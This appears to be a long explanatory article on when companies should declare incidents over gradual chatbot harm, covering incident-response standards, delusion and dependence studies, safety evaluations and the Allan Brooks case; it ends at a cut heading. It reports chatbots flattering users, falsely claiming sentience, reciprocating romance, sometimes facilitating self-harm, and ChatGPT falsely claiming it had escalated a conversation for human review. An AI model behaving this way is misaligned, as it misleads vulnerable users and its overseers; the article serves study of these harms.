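# Declaring incidents when chatbots harm vulnerable users gradually

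## What declaring an incident means and why slow harm is hard to declare

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Most people who talk to one come to no harm, but some have come to serious harm over weeks or months of conversation. They became more convinced of false beliefs, withdrew from friends and family, or moved closer to suicide. How much the chatbot contributed is often disputed. Such harm is cumulative, meaning that it builds over many exchanges, even if no single one is serious.

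Companies that run online services have a routine for handling problems. It starts with an incident declaration, which is the formal decision that an event or pattern needs an organised response. The declaration assigns an owner, a severity and deadlines. Security teams developed this routine for break-ins and outages, where staff can usually work out the hour the trouble began. A person who slips into delusion over six weeks does so without a clear starting point, and the company may never consider declaring an incident.

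### Chatbots and the clinical terms

A general-purpose assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a chatbot for writing, coding, searching and general questions. A companion chatbot is one that its maker sells as a friend, partner or character. But people also use ChatGPT for life advice, coaching and support, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, defines them by what a system can do, whatever its maker calls it. In its analysis of the bill, the California State Assembly described a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across many interactions. Bots that only handle customer service are excluded, but a general-purpose assistant might well qualify under this definition.

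Psychosis is a collection of symptoms that involve some loss of contact with reality. *Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, lists delusions among the typical symptoms. Delusions are false beliefs, such as that people on television are sending the viewer special messages. Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, often with little sleep and inflated confidence. OpenAI gave the example of someone who, after two nights without sleep, concludes they are invincible and tells the chatbot they can drive around the clock. People with these conditions are vulnerable users because the same conversation is more likely to harm them than it is to harm someone else.

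Newspapers often write of "AI psychosis". Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, prefers "AI-associated psychosis" and explains why in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*. Heavy chatbot use may be an early symptom of an episode, as very frequent showers are for one patient with bipolar disorder, or it may worsen or hasten an episode that was coming anyway. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but says nobody knows for sure.

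Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the facts. Emotional dependence is relying on a chatbot in a way that displaces other relationships, or that is hard to stop and causes distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) sets the threshold at exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Sarma's group, which is building a screening questionnaire, separates relational dependence (preferring the chatbot's company to that of family or friends) from functional dependence (no longer being able to complete tasks without it). Sarma thinks neither is necessarily a problem by itself, but that the combination of signs may be worrying.

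### What changes when someone declares

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision of SP 800-61, the standard American guide to incident response, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login, and an adverse event as one with a negative consequence. An event is a cybersecurity incident only if it jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system without lawful authority, violates a law or policy, or imminently threatens to do either.

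An organisation declares an incident when adverse events meet criteria that it has defined beforehand. Analysts apply the criteria to the known and assumed characteristics of the events, and they allow for known false positives. They do not have to wait until they are certain. Nelson and colleagues also warn that although the signs of an incident may be more obvious later in an attack, its impact may be much larger by then.

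Before a declaration, a worrying log entry concerns only whoever happened to notice it. Afterwards, the response plan comes into force. The guide recommends that organisations consider naming an incident lead. Staff estimate the incident's severity and urgency, because resources are limited and they should not simply handle incidents in order of arrival. They collect evidence and preserve its integrity and provenance. Each assigned action gets an expected time frame, and somebody tracks it. The team then notifies those who need to know, inside and outside the organisation, on the plan's schedule. Declaring an incident does not settle who was at fault, but it does make identifiable people responsible if nothing is done.

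### A break-in and a six-week slide

The previous edition of the guide, from 2012, arranged the work in a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, in which the team reviews what happened and uses the lessons to improve its preparation. A break-in fits this cycle well. Suppose an attacker steals an administrator's password and copies customer records from a server. The company already has a plan, backups and logging. An alert flags a login at an odd hour, and an analyst finds the copying, checks it against the criteria and declares an incident. The team disables the account and disconnects the server, then fixes the security weakness, restores the machine from a clean backup and confirms that it works. Someone declares the recovery over and writes an after-action report.

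Revision 3 replaced the circle with the six Functions of NIST's wider Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which is now an ongoing part of running the organisation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response. Review has become a continuous activity called Improvement, which draws lessons from every Function. Nelson and colleagues explain that in 2012 incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and teams usually finished dealing with them within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and teams should often share lessons as soon as they learn them. The new model suits slow harm better than the old circle did, but it still has a declaration at the start of the response and another at the end of recovery.

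Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with an essay on number patterns. In the second week, the user starts asking about patterns in licence plates, and the chatbot treats them as an interesting puzzle. By the fourth week, the user sleeps little, has stopped answering friends and asks whether the patterns are messages. The chatbot's replies are warm and carefully hedged. In the sixth week, the user is certain that the messages are orders, and relatives take the user to hospital.

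Preparation is the part of incident response that carries over best to gradual harm, since a chatbot company can write criteria, train reviewers and keep records like any other company. Choosing the criteria is harder. In this case, nobody has broken into anything, and the service has stayed available. Only the part of the NIST definition about violating a policy could apply, and only if the company had written a policy that this pattern violates.

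Psychosis seldom has a clear onset to detect. According to NIMH, changes in behaviour often come first, including withdrawal, disturbed sleep and unusual or overly intense ideas. The psychiatrist interviewed in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* studies people in this early stage, most of whom have attenuated delusions, which are weaker forms of the full belief. People also commonly have psychotic symptoms for more than a year before they receive treatment. An investigator could defend dating the user's incident from the first licence plate, the first sleepless night or the hospital admission. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists when an AI incident begins and ends among the field's unsolved questions, along with whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

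The company also cannot count on users to report the harm. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents. They argue that diffuse harms may be discovered only when those affected report them. But unlike a customer whose software crashes, a user who believes that the chatbot has helped them decode secret orders sees nothing to report.

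Analysis is also difficult, because there may be no faulty output to find. UCSF Magazine gives the example of a patient with health worries who describes an ache to ChatGPT. It tells her that the ache sounds normal but that she should call a doctor if more serious symptoms appear. She asks the same thing 20 times a day. Each answer is appropriate, but the repetition could be making her anxiety worse. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests in which a grading model checks whether the chatbot has produced disallowed output, including content that fosters unhealthy emotional dependence. These tests are useful, but all 20 answers would presumably pass them.

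Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) met the same obstacle in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, when they applied a set of escalation criteria to ten AI incidents. For psychological harm, they could not answer the usual causal question from a single interaction, which is whether the harm would have occurred without the AI. Their framework escalated the case only after they grouped many minor interactions and assessed them together. They acknowledge that the exercise rests on the assessors' own judgement. Research on heavy use is at least consistent with the idea that the amount of conversation can matter as well as its content. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes a joint project by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. Those who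 used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though that could also be because lonely or unwell people use it more.

Sometimes the record does contain a clear failure, but only late in the conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows, so that ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. An analyst can identify that message as a failure, but the user may have been in danger for weeks before it was sent.

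Containment means stopping an incident from spreading. Disconnecting a server does this with little harm to anyone but its owner. Suspending a user's account would end the conversation, but it would leave the belief in place and might take away a dependent person's main support. The company can instead withdraw the model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an overly flattering ChatGPT update, but that changes the product for everyone and does not help people it has already affected. In a break-in, the team also searches other machines for signs of the same attacker, because the incident may otherwise continue unseen. With a chatbot, the team would have to search other people's private conversations for a pattern that is hard to define.

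Recovery should end with a return to normal operation, but normal is hard to define here. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that around 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would be unwell even if chatbots did not exist, so the company cannot wait for the figure to reach zero before it closes the incident. Gomez and colleagues call such ongoing harm across a large population a standing condition, with no distinct start and no point of resolution. An individual case may not have a clear end either, since psychotic symptoms sometimes return after successful treatment.

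### Three separate decisions

People who ask why a company "did nothing" about a user in trouble may mean any of three decisions: whether to help that user, whether to declare an incident about the product, and whether to report to an authority. These decisions require different evidence and take different amounts of time.

The fastest response is to help the individual user. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate someone whom OpenAI may alert. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained reviewers then assess the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message with no chat details or transcripts. Nobody has to decide whether ChatGPT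 caused the distress, and a false alarm means an awkward phone call and some loss of privacy. The feature covers only self-harm, so the user with the licence plates would not have triggered it by talking about messages and orders. OpenAI handles threats to other people separately. As of August 2025, it might refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others to the police, but it did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

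The decision to declare a product-level incident depends on whether the chatbot is contributing to harm that may reach other people. One user's crisis can be the first sign of this, but it can also have nothing to do with the product. A company may also have good grounds to declare before it can identify anyone who has been harmed, for example because a new model has become more sycophantic. A well-meaning company can easily confuse this decision with helping individual users. If reviewers close each alert within the hour and nobody is responsible for reading the closed cases together, the company won't declare an incident even after a hundred alerts.

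Reporting to an authority depends on legal definitions, which may differ from the company's own. The European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidance that the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" but not an "incident", and requires reports only of serious incidents. A company can therefore declare an incident and respond to it in full without having to report it to the regulator. A company can also have a legal duty to report when it hasn't declared an incident. Bass, Berry & Sims, a law firm, notes that SB 243 will require annual reporting from operators of companion chatbots, starting in July 2027.

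When an incident must be reported, the deadlines are short. Sidhu and colleagues give the AI Act's limits as 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which adds updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. It is not obvious when the final report would be due for a harm that has no clear resolution.

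Companies may hesitate to report an incident for fear of seeming to confess. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not consider a report an admission of wrongdoing, though the firm adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. According to the same commentary, the Commission wants providers to keep records before anything serious happens because information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered, and easily lost or overwritten by the time the provider learns of it. The lead-up to a break-in may be a few hours of logs, but for the user with the licence plates it is six weeks of conversation, most of which nobody had a reason to keep.

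## How harm builds over weeks of conversation

Conversation with a chatbot can change what a user believes because each exchange affects the next. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) describes how a person typically begins with harmless everyday use, then drifts towards unusual beliefs, which the chatbot affirms and amplifies.

### The loop between user and model

The loop starts when the user mentions a belief or a worry, often tentatively. The model agrees or takes the idea further. Training may be part of the reason. Developers commonly adjust chatbots using people's ratings of their answers, and *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic et al., 2026) suggests that this may inadvertently lead models to feed a user's confirmation bias. The user comes away a little more certain, and has a reason to return if friends were less receptive. Longer sessions can also mean less time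 with people who would disagree.

Earlier exchanges influence a chatbot's later replies because it generates each reply from the text in its context window, the stretch of conversation the model can process at once. This text includes the user's claims and the model's own earlier agreement, which makes further agreement more likely. Some chatbots also have a memory feature that carries details from past conversations into new ones, so even in a new chat, the chatbot may still treat a belief from an earlier one as established.

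If a chatbot's replies drive part of the escalation, changing them should slow it. *AI Psychosis* (2026) offers some support for this. Escalation was substantially weaker when the chatbot's replies took account of a running score of the user's delusion-related language.

### What the harmful conversations contain

Few researchers have seen the full record of such a case. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The median conversation was 14 messages long, but the average user had about 250 conversations, so a reviewer who read just one would often have seen very little of what was happening to the user.

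The Stanford-led team defined 28 codes, each recording whether a message shows a particular behaviour. Some codes apply to users and others to chatbots. They cover sycophancy, delusional content, romantic or platonic attachment, the user's mental health, and harm to oneself or others. There were too many messages to label by hand, so the team used a Gemini model, giving it the three preceding messages as context for each one. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the majority label from human reviewers 77.9% of the time, though agreement was much worse for some codes. Two team members also checked every message the model flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts.

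The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5%, they attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, for example by saying an insight could become a multi-billion-dollar business. In 21.2%, they misrepresented themselves as sentient, meaning conscious or able to feel. Of the users' messages, 15.5% showed delusional thinking. All 19 users expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot, and the chatbots often reciprocated. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within its next few messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience.

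Some of these behaviours were also associated with longer conversations. Moore and colleagues estimated that after either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Claims of sentience and of grand significance also preceded longer exchanges. This could be because attachment and flattery keep people talking, or because users who are already absorbed both talk for longer and draw out such replies. The researchers leave both possibilities open.

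The study can't show how common such spirals are, because many participants came from a support group, some had already appeared in the press, and the team excluded logs without signs of delusion. It also had no logs from unharmed users for comparison, so the chatbots may have been just as sycophantic with them. The logs came without official diagnoses or other records of how the users' mental health changed.

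A larger collection of cases gives more information about outcomes but much less about the conversations. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts from an online form run by the Human Line Project, a support group for people who report harm from chatbots. Affected users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. The Human Line Project also supplied some of the logs for the Stanford-led study, so some cases may appear in both.

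Raters with clinical experience found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts (55%). Grandiose beliefs were more common than persecutory ones, and nearly half of the 102 involved a belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had reportedly validated the user's beliefs. Only three of the 185 accounts clearly described a chatbot challenging the user's beliefs. Isolation was the most common outcome (57%), followed by relationship breakdown (33%), hospital admission (21%) and job loss (17%). Four accounts, all second-hand, described a death by suicide.

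The harm was rarely quick. Among the 64 accounts that gave a figure, people had used chatbots for a median of 12 months. Among the 84 that gave the length of symptoms, the median was four months. Most of the dated cases began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its overly flattering ChatGPT update and also began letting ChatGPT draw on past chats. That timing fits the loop, but Morrin and colleagues caution that it may only reflect the growing number of users.

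The content of the accounts also depends on who wrote them. Isolation appeared in 84% of second-hand accounts, against 31% of first-hand ones. Loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognised being unwell, appeared in 60% against 22%. Users may not have seen what their families saw, or families may have reported mostly the worst cases. Nobody verified the accounts, and everyone who filled in the form had come to report harm. Morrin and colleagues treat their results as an early warning and make no claim about prevalence or cause.

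### What heavy use shows about cause

To learn about cause, researchers need to study people other than those who came forward because something went wrong. The joint project by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied ordinary users in two ways. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) collected 4,076 survey responses and ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection. They then looked more closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of them rarely triggered any given classifier, but a few, whom an average across all users would hide, triggered one in more than half of their conversations.

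Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users over three months. Emotional cues stayed level or became less frequent for most, but increased for a small group. The team could not tell whether the model or events in these users' lives had caused the increase.

The month-long experiment came closer to testing cause, but for different variables. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Heavier use was still linked to worse outcomes, including loneliness and emotional dependence, after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels.

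But participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum. Those who were less sociable at the start used ChatGPT slightly more, so some of the association probably reflects isolation leading to heavier use. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised less, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

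Participants also spent little time with the chatbot, averaging about five minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, far less than someone who talks through the night. Rare outcomes are even harder to study this way. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% a week for possible psychosis or mania, a group of 981 would be expected to include fewer than one such person in a given week. The experiment provides some evidence about loneliness among typical users, but very little about how someone becomes delusional.

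Later studies changed whether people used AI at all, which is a better test of cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who stopped using AI became less lonely than a control group. The benefit was greater for people with older ChatGPT accounts, but their usual daily time with AI made no difference. If this holds up, a company that looks only at daily hours could miss account age, the more relevant measure.

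Studies that follow users over time have had mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or social health, and the word games were more habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being, but only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned for the second survey. These results suggest that heavy or prolonged use is a reason to look more closely at a user, but weak evidence that the chatbot has harmed them.

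### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI gave a more specific reason to worry about long conversations in August 2025, when it admitted that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. It explained that parts of the model's safety training may degrade. OpenAI was also researching how to keep responding appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then starts another. That problem matters at least as much as length if harm is spread over hundreds of short conversations.

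Most safety tests would miss both problems. According to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), most evaluations still present the user's distress in a single message. Longer tests can give very different results. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models with a persistently adversarial simulated user. The share of replies that were safe fell from at least 85% at the start to between 15% and 44% by the 101st turn.

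Vulnerable users are not usually trying to defeat the safeguards, so a better test would use their own words. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from the logs of 18 of the harmed users. The tested model receives a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. A second model checks the reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or failing to discourage self-harm. For the next message, the test goes back to the original conversation and leaves out the tested model's reply, so every model receives the same history.

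Newer models did much better than the ones the users had talked to. The original replies showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming sentience, in 86.2% of cases, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Part of that gap arises because the researchers chose excerpts from conversations that had gone badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, its rate was 50.3%, even though it had written most of the original replies. Progress also varied between companies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still showed these behaviours in 64.1% of cases.

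Models still failed more often in longer conversations. The standard excerpts had at most 20 messages. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The test does not include memory features, and a model's own conversation might never have reached the same point. Companies have since released newer models, so the exact rates are already dated. Still, the results suggest that the problem did not end with GPT-4o.

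Sterna and colleagues approximated a slow decline with 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from a stressed and isolated user whose odd experiences gradually turn into psychotic ideas. In late 2025 they sent the same messages to 15 models, and four raters judged when each model began to treat the user's experiences as a possible mental health problem. Claude Opus 4.5 did so on day 5. GPT-5.1 Instant first did so on day 7, but not consistently until day 21, and GPT-4o did so on day 22. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never did.

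Recognising the problem did not guarantee a protective response. Neither version of GPT-5.1 ever advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, which Sterna and colleagues considered premature because the user had so far described only mild experiences. A model that reacts this early would presumably also alarm many people who are just tired or curious. Each model had only one conversation with a fixed script, so the exact days may not mean much, but there is a large difference between advising a break in the first week and never advising one.

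In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, models scored 0.685 on multi-turn tasks and 0.742 on single-turn tasks. The researchers could not tell whether the models got worse as conversations went on or the longer tasks were simply harder. Clinicians also labeled the conversations turn by turn. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they reached 0.64 when judging the final reply but only about 0.03 for individual turns. The researchers withdrew the turn-by-turn analysis. An investigator who has to identify the message at which a conversation went wrong may face the same difficulty, even with the full transcript and expert help.

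### Delusion, dependence and suicidal crisis

The loop can lead to different kinds of harm, and each leaves different evidence. The evidence of delusion is mostly in the text. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) proposes that delusions develop in four phases. In the second, the user looks for patterns and seeks validation. In the third, the belief becomes more fixed, and the user turns away from outside views and makes the chatbot the sole confidant. A reviewer can compare early and late messages and see which claims the chatbot endorsed. As with the licence plates, the user may report nothing. Fiction makes the text harder to interpret. One participant in the chat-log study began by generating stories with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

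A user's conversations may look almost entirely ordinary even when they depend on the chatbot. Better signs of dependence are how often they return, how long they stay, what they give up to use it, and whether they have tried to stop. In the MIT experiment, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence among heavy users. A search for emotional language would miss someone who cannot make an ordinary decision without asking the chatbot.

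Unlike people with delusions, dependent users often recognise the problem themselves. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities about chatbot addiction and the dangers of AI. They classed 176 posts as mainly about addiction and dependency, and 153 as mainly about relapse, recovery and support. One user described about a year of dependence before a distressing reply gave them a reason to stop. These communities attract people who already see their use as a problem, so the posts provide little evidence about users who don't.

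A suicidal crisis may appear in only a handful of messages. The chat-log study found 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm among more than 390,000. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Explicit statements are the easiest for a monitor to catch, but some users speak in euphemisms or never mention their intentions. The months beforehand can matter too, as in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before his death by suicide. A company may therefore need to get a user help within minutes of a few alarming messages, even though the longer history takes weeks to understand.

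The same person can experience more than one of these patterns of harm. One of the 19 users in the chat-log study believed that the chatbot was sentient, declared love for it and later died by suicide. Separate teams reviewing the delusional content, the attachment and the suicidal messages would each have seen only part of that history.

### A conversation that passes every check

In this invented example, a woman who lives alone asks a chatbot for help with a noisy neighbour. The table shows one exchange from each week.

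| Week | The exchange | A check on this exchange alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She wants a polite letter about noise at night, and the chatbot drafts one. | Ordinary writing help |
| 2 | She asks how to document the noise. The chatbot suggests a diary with dates and times. | Standard advice for tenants |
| 3 | She says the noise starts whenever she sits down. The chatbot sympathises and says the diary will help to show a pattern. | Kind, with no false claim |
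| 4 | Her sister thinks she is imagining things. The chatbot drafts a gentle message asking the sister for some space. | Respectful and common |
| 5 | She wants to stay awake to record the nights. The chatbot gives tips on caffeine and recommends a nap the next day. | Harmless, and mentions rest |
| 6 | She asks for a summary to send to the police. The chatbot lists 41 diary entries and calls them a consistent pattern. | Faithful to the diary |

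Nobody mentions suicide or threatens anyone, and the chatbot never says it loves her or claims to be conscious. Showing the checker the three preceding messages, as in the chat-log study, would probably not help, because the relevant changes took place over weeks. Read together, the exchanges show that the woman is sleeping less, has pushed away her sister and now believes that her neighbour is tracking her movements. In six weeks, the chatbot never offered another explanation or asked how she was. It also suggested the diary and later presented the entries as evidence that she was right.

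But the neighbour may really be noisy. A tenant with a genuine complaint could send almost the same messages in weeks 1, 2 and 6, and would be rightly annoyed if the chatbot asked about their mental health. The exchanges in weeks 3 to 5 are more worrying, but even a reviewer who reads all six weeks could not be sure. Her sister could probably tell after one visit, but has only received a gentle message asking for space.

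## What a company can detect and count in its own conversations

The woman's sister has seen one message, but the company that runs the chatbot may have all six weeks of them. It can search her conversations and every other user's for warning signs. What it finds will depend on how much text it examines at a time and how many false alarms it will accept.

### One message, one conversation or a whole history

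Staff cannot read hundreds of millions of conversations, so software screens them first. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "possible suicidal intent". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among the company's detection tools. A classifier can work on a single message, a whole conversation or everything a user has written over several weeks.

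| What the system examines | What it needs | What it misses | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | The message, perhaps with a few before it | Repetition, slow change, and hints that depend on earlier remarks | Lowest, because the company can discard the text after the check |
| One conversation | The full transcript so far | Harm spread over many short chats | Software reads the whole exchange, including parts that have nothing to do with any risk |
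| One user's history | Weeks of chats, or notes on them, linked to one account | Chats on other accounts or services, and life offline | Highest, because the company keeps sensitive records and draws conclusions from them |

Checking single messages is cheap and works best on explicit statements. It would pass all 20 of the reassuring answers about an ache.

*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, a 2025 feasibility study, tests a way to check whole conversations for signs of a parasocial relationship, a one-sided attachment that feels mutual to the person who has it. As the chat goes on, a second model evaluates each user message and chatbot reply together with all the preceding dialogue, so it could treat a tenth declaration of affection differently from the first. Because the model has to reread the conversation at every turn, long conversations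 require a lot of computation to check.

Such a system would still start over with each new chat. A company has to link a user's conversations and keep them, or at least notes on them, to follow harm that is spread over hundreds of short chats, as in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. Privacy is an obstacle to this. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in *Who's in Charge?*, but privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. They acknowledge that some questions, such as whether users acted on the chatbot's advice, need context from several conversations.

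Usage records are often a better guide to dependence than transcripts, and they are less intrusive. A company can see, without reading any messages, that someone has chatted until four in the morning every night for two weeks. But these records are still personal information, and a night-shift worker's would look much the same.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

In an interview for Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's safety systems lead, suggested in October 2025 that ChatGPT's memory could help it understand how and why a person was struggling. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced a narrower version of this idea called "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier conversations that may bear on a serious risk.

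A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. If a user hints at self-harm on Monday and asks an ambiguous question in a new chat on Thursday, the model can use notes from the first conversation to recognise that the question may be dangerous, withhold harmful details and direct the user to support. Mental health experts advised OpenAI on when to create notes, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider them.

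OpenAI tested the summaries together with new training on recognising risk within a conversation. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% and 52% respectively. These results are encouraging, given that OpenAI had described the problem as unsolved nine months earlier. But the conversations were simulated and deliberately difficult, and OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% safe responses to 90%, or from 20% to 30%.

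The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score is slightly worrying because an error in a summary can affect later conversations as well as the current one. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries.

The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, not delusion or emotional dependence. OpenAI names biology and cyber safety as possible extensions. There may be good reasons to start with acute risks, since they are easier to define and many users would object to a company keeping notes on their unusual beliefs. But in the licence plate example, ChatGPT's ordinary memory feature might carry the user's theory into a new chat, while no safety summary would include the lost sleep or the friends the user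 had stopped answering.

OpenAI presents the summaries as an aid to the chatbot's replies. They could presumably also help the company decide when to declare an incident, since a sudden rise in new summaries might be a sign that something in the product had changed.

### The Allan Brooks case

A company can also have the right tools and fail to use them. Over three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) puts his time in the conversation at 300 hours, or about 14 hours a day. Brooks stopped believing this with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

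Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for nearly four years, later obtained the full transcript from Brooks. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, it is longer than all seven Harry Potter books. Adler ran it through classifiers that OpenAI had developed for its research with MIT and released publicly. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

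As with the logs Moore and colleagues studied, there are no figures for unharmed users for comparison, so the classifiers may be able to identify a bad model but not a user in danger. Identifying a bad model would still have helped in deciding whether to declare an incident about the product. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the excessive validation, but that their signal was disconnected from the rest of the company's safety process. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's investigators were not yet searching conversations for psychological distress at the time. A simple count of hours of use would probably have singled out Brooks too.

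Brooks eventually realised what had happened and told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT claimed to be escalating it for internal review. A few hours later, it claimed that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), a blog post that reprints long extracts from Adler's analysis, includes these answers.

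These claims were false. ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether OpenAI's automatic systems had flagged the conversation. Adler knew this from working at the company, but the claims were so emphatic that he asked OpenAI whether it had added the ability, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not. Such false assurances can also do harm, because a user who believes that staff are already investigating has less reason to contact them.

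Brooks was sceptical enough to write to OpenAI's support team. He described severe psychological harm, offered full transcripts and warned that other users might be less lucky. After some automated messages, he received a personal reply that explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it stored. He asked support to escalate his case to the trust and safety or legal team. The next reply was a generic message about chatbots making mistakes, which encouraged him to give bad responses a thumbs-down.

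Thumbs-down ratings are a poor way to find this kind of harm. Sharma and colleagues examined feedback from Claude users and found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs.

Brooks's email was much better evidence than any rating, because he had recovered enough to understand what had happened and described it in plain language, with the records attached. The support team could recognise this without a classifier and needed only instructions about where to send it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress and begun encouraging breaks during long sessions.

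### Estimates of how many users show signs

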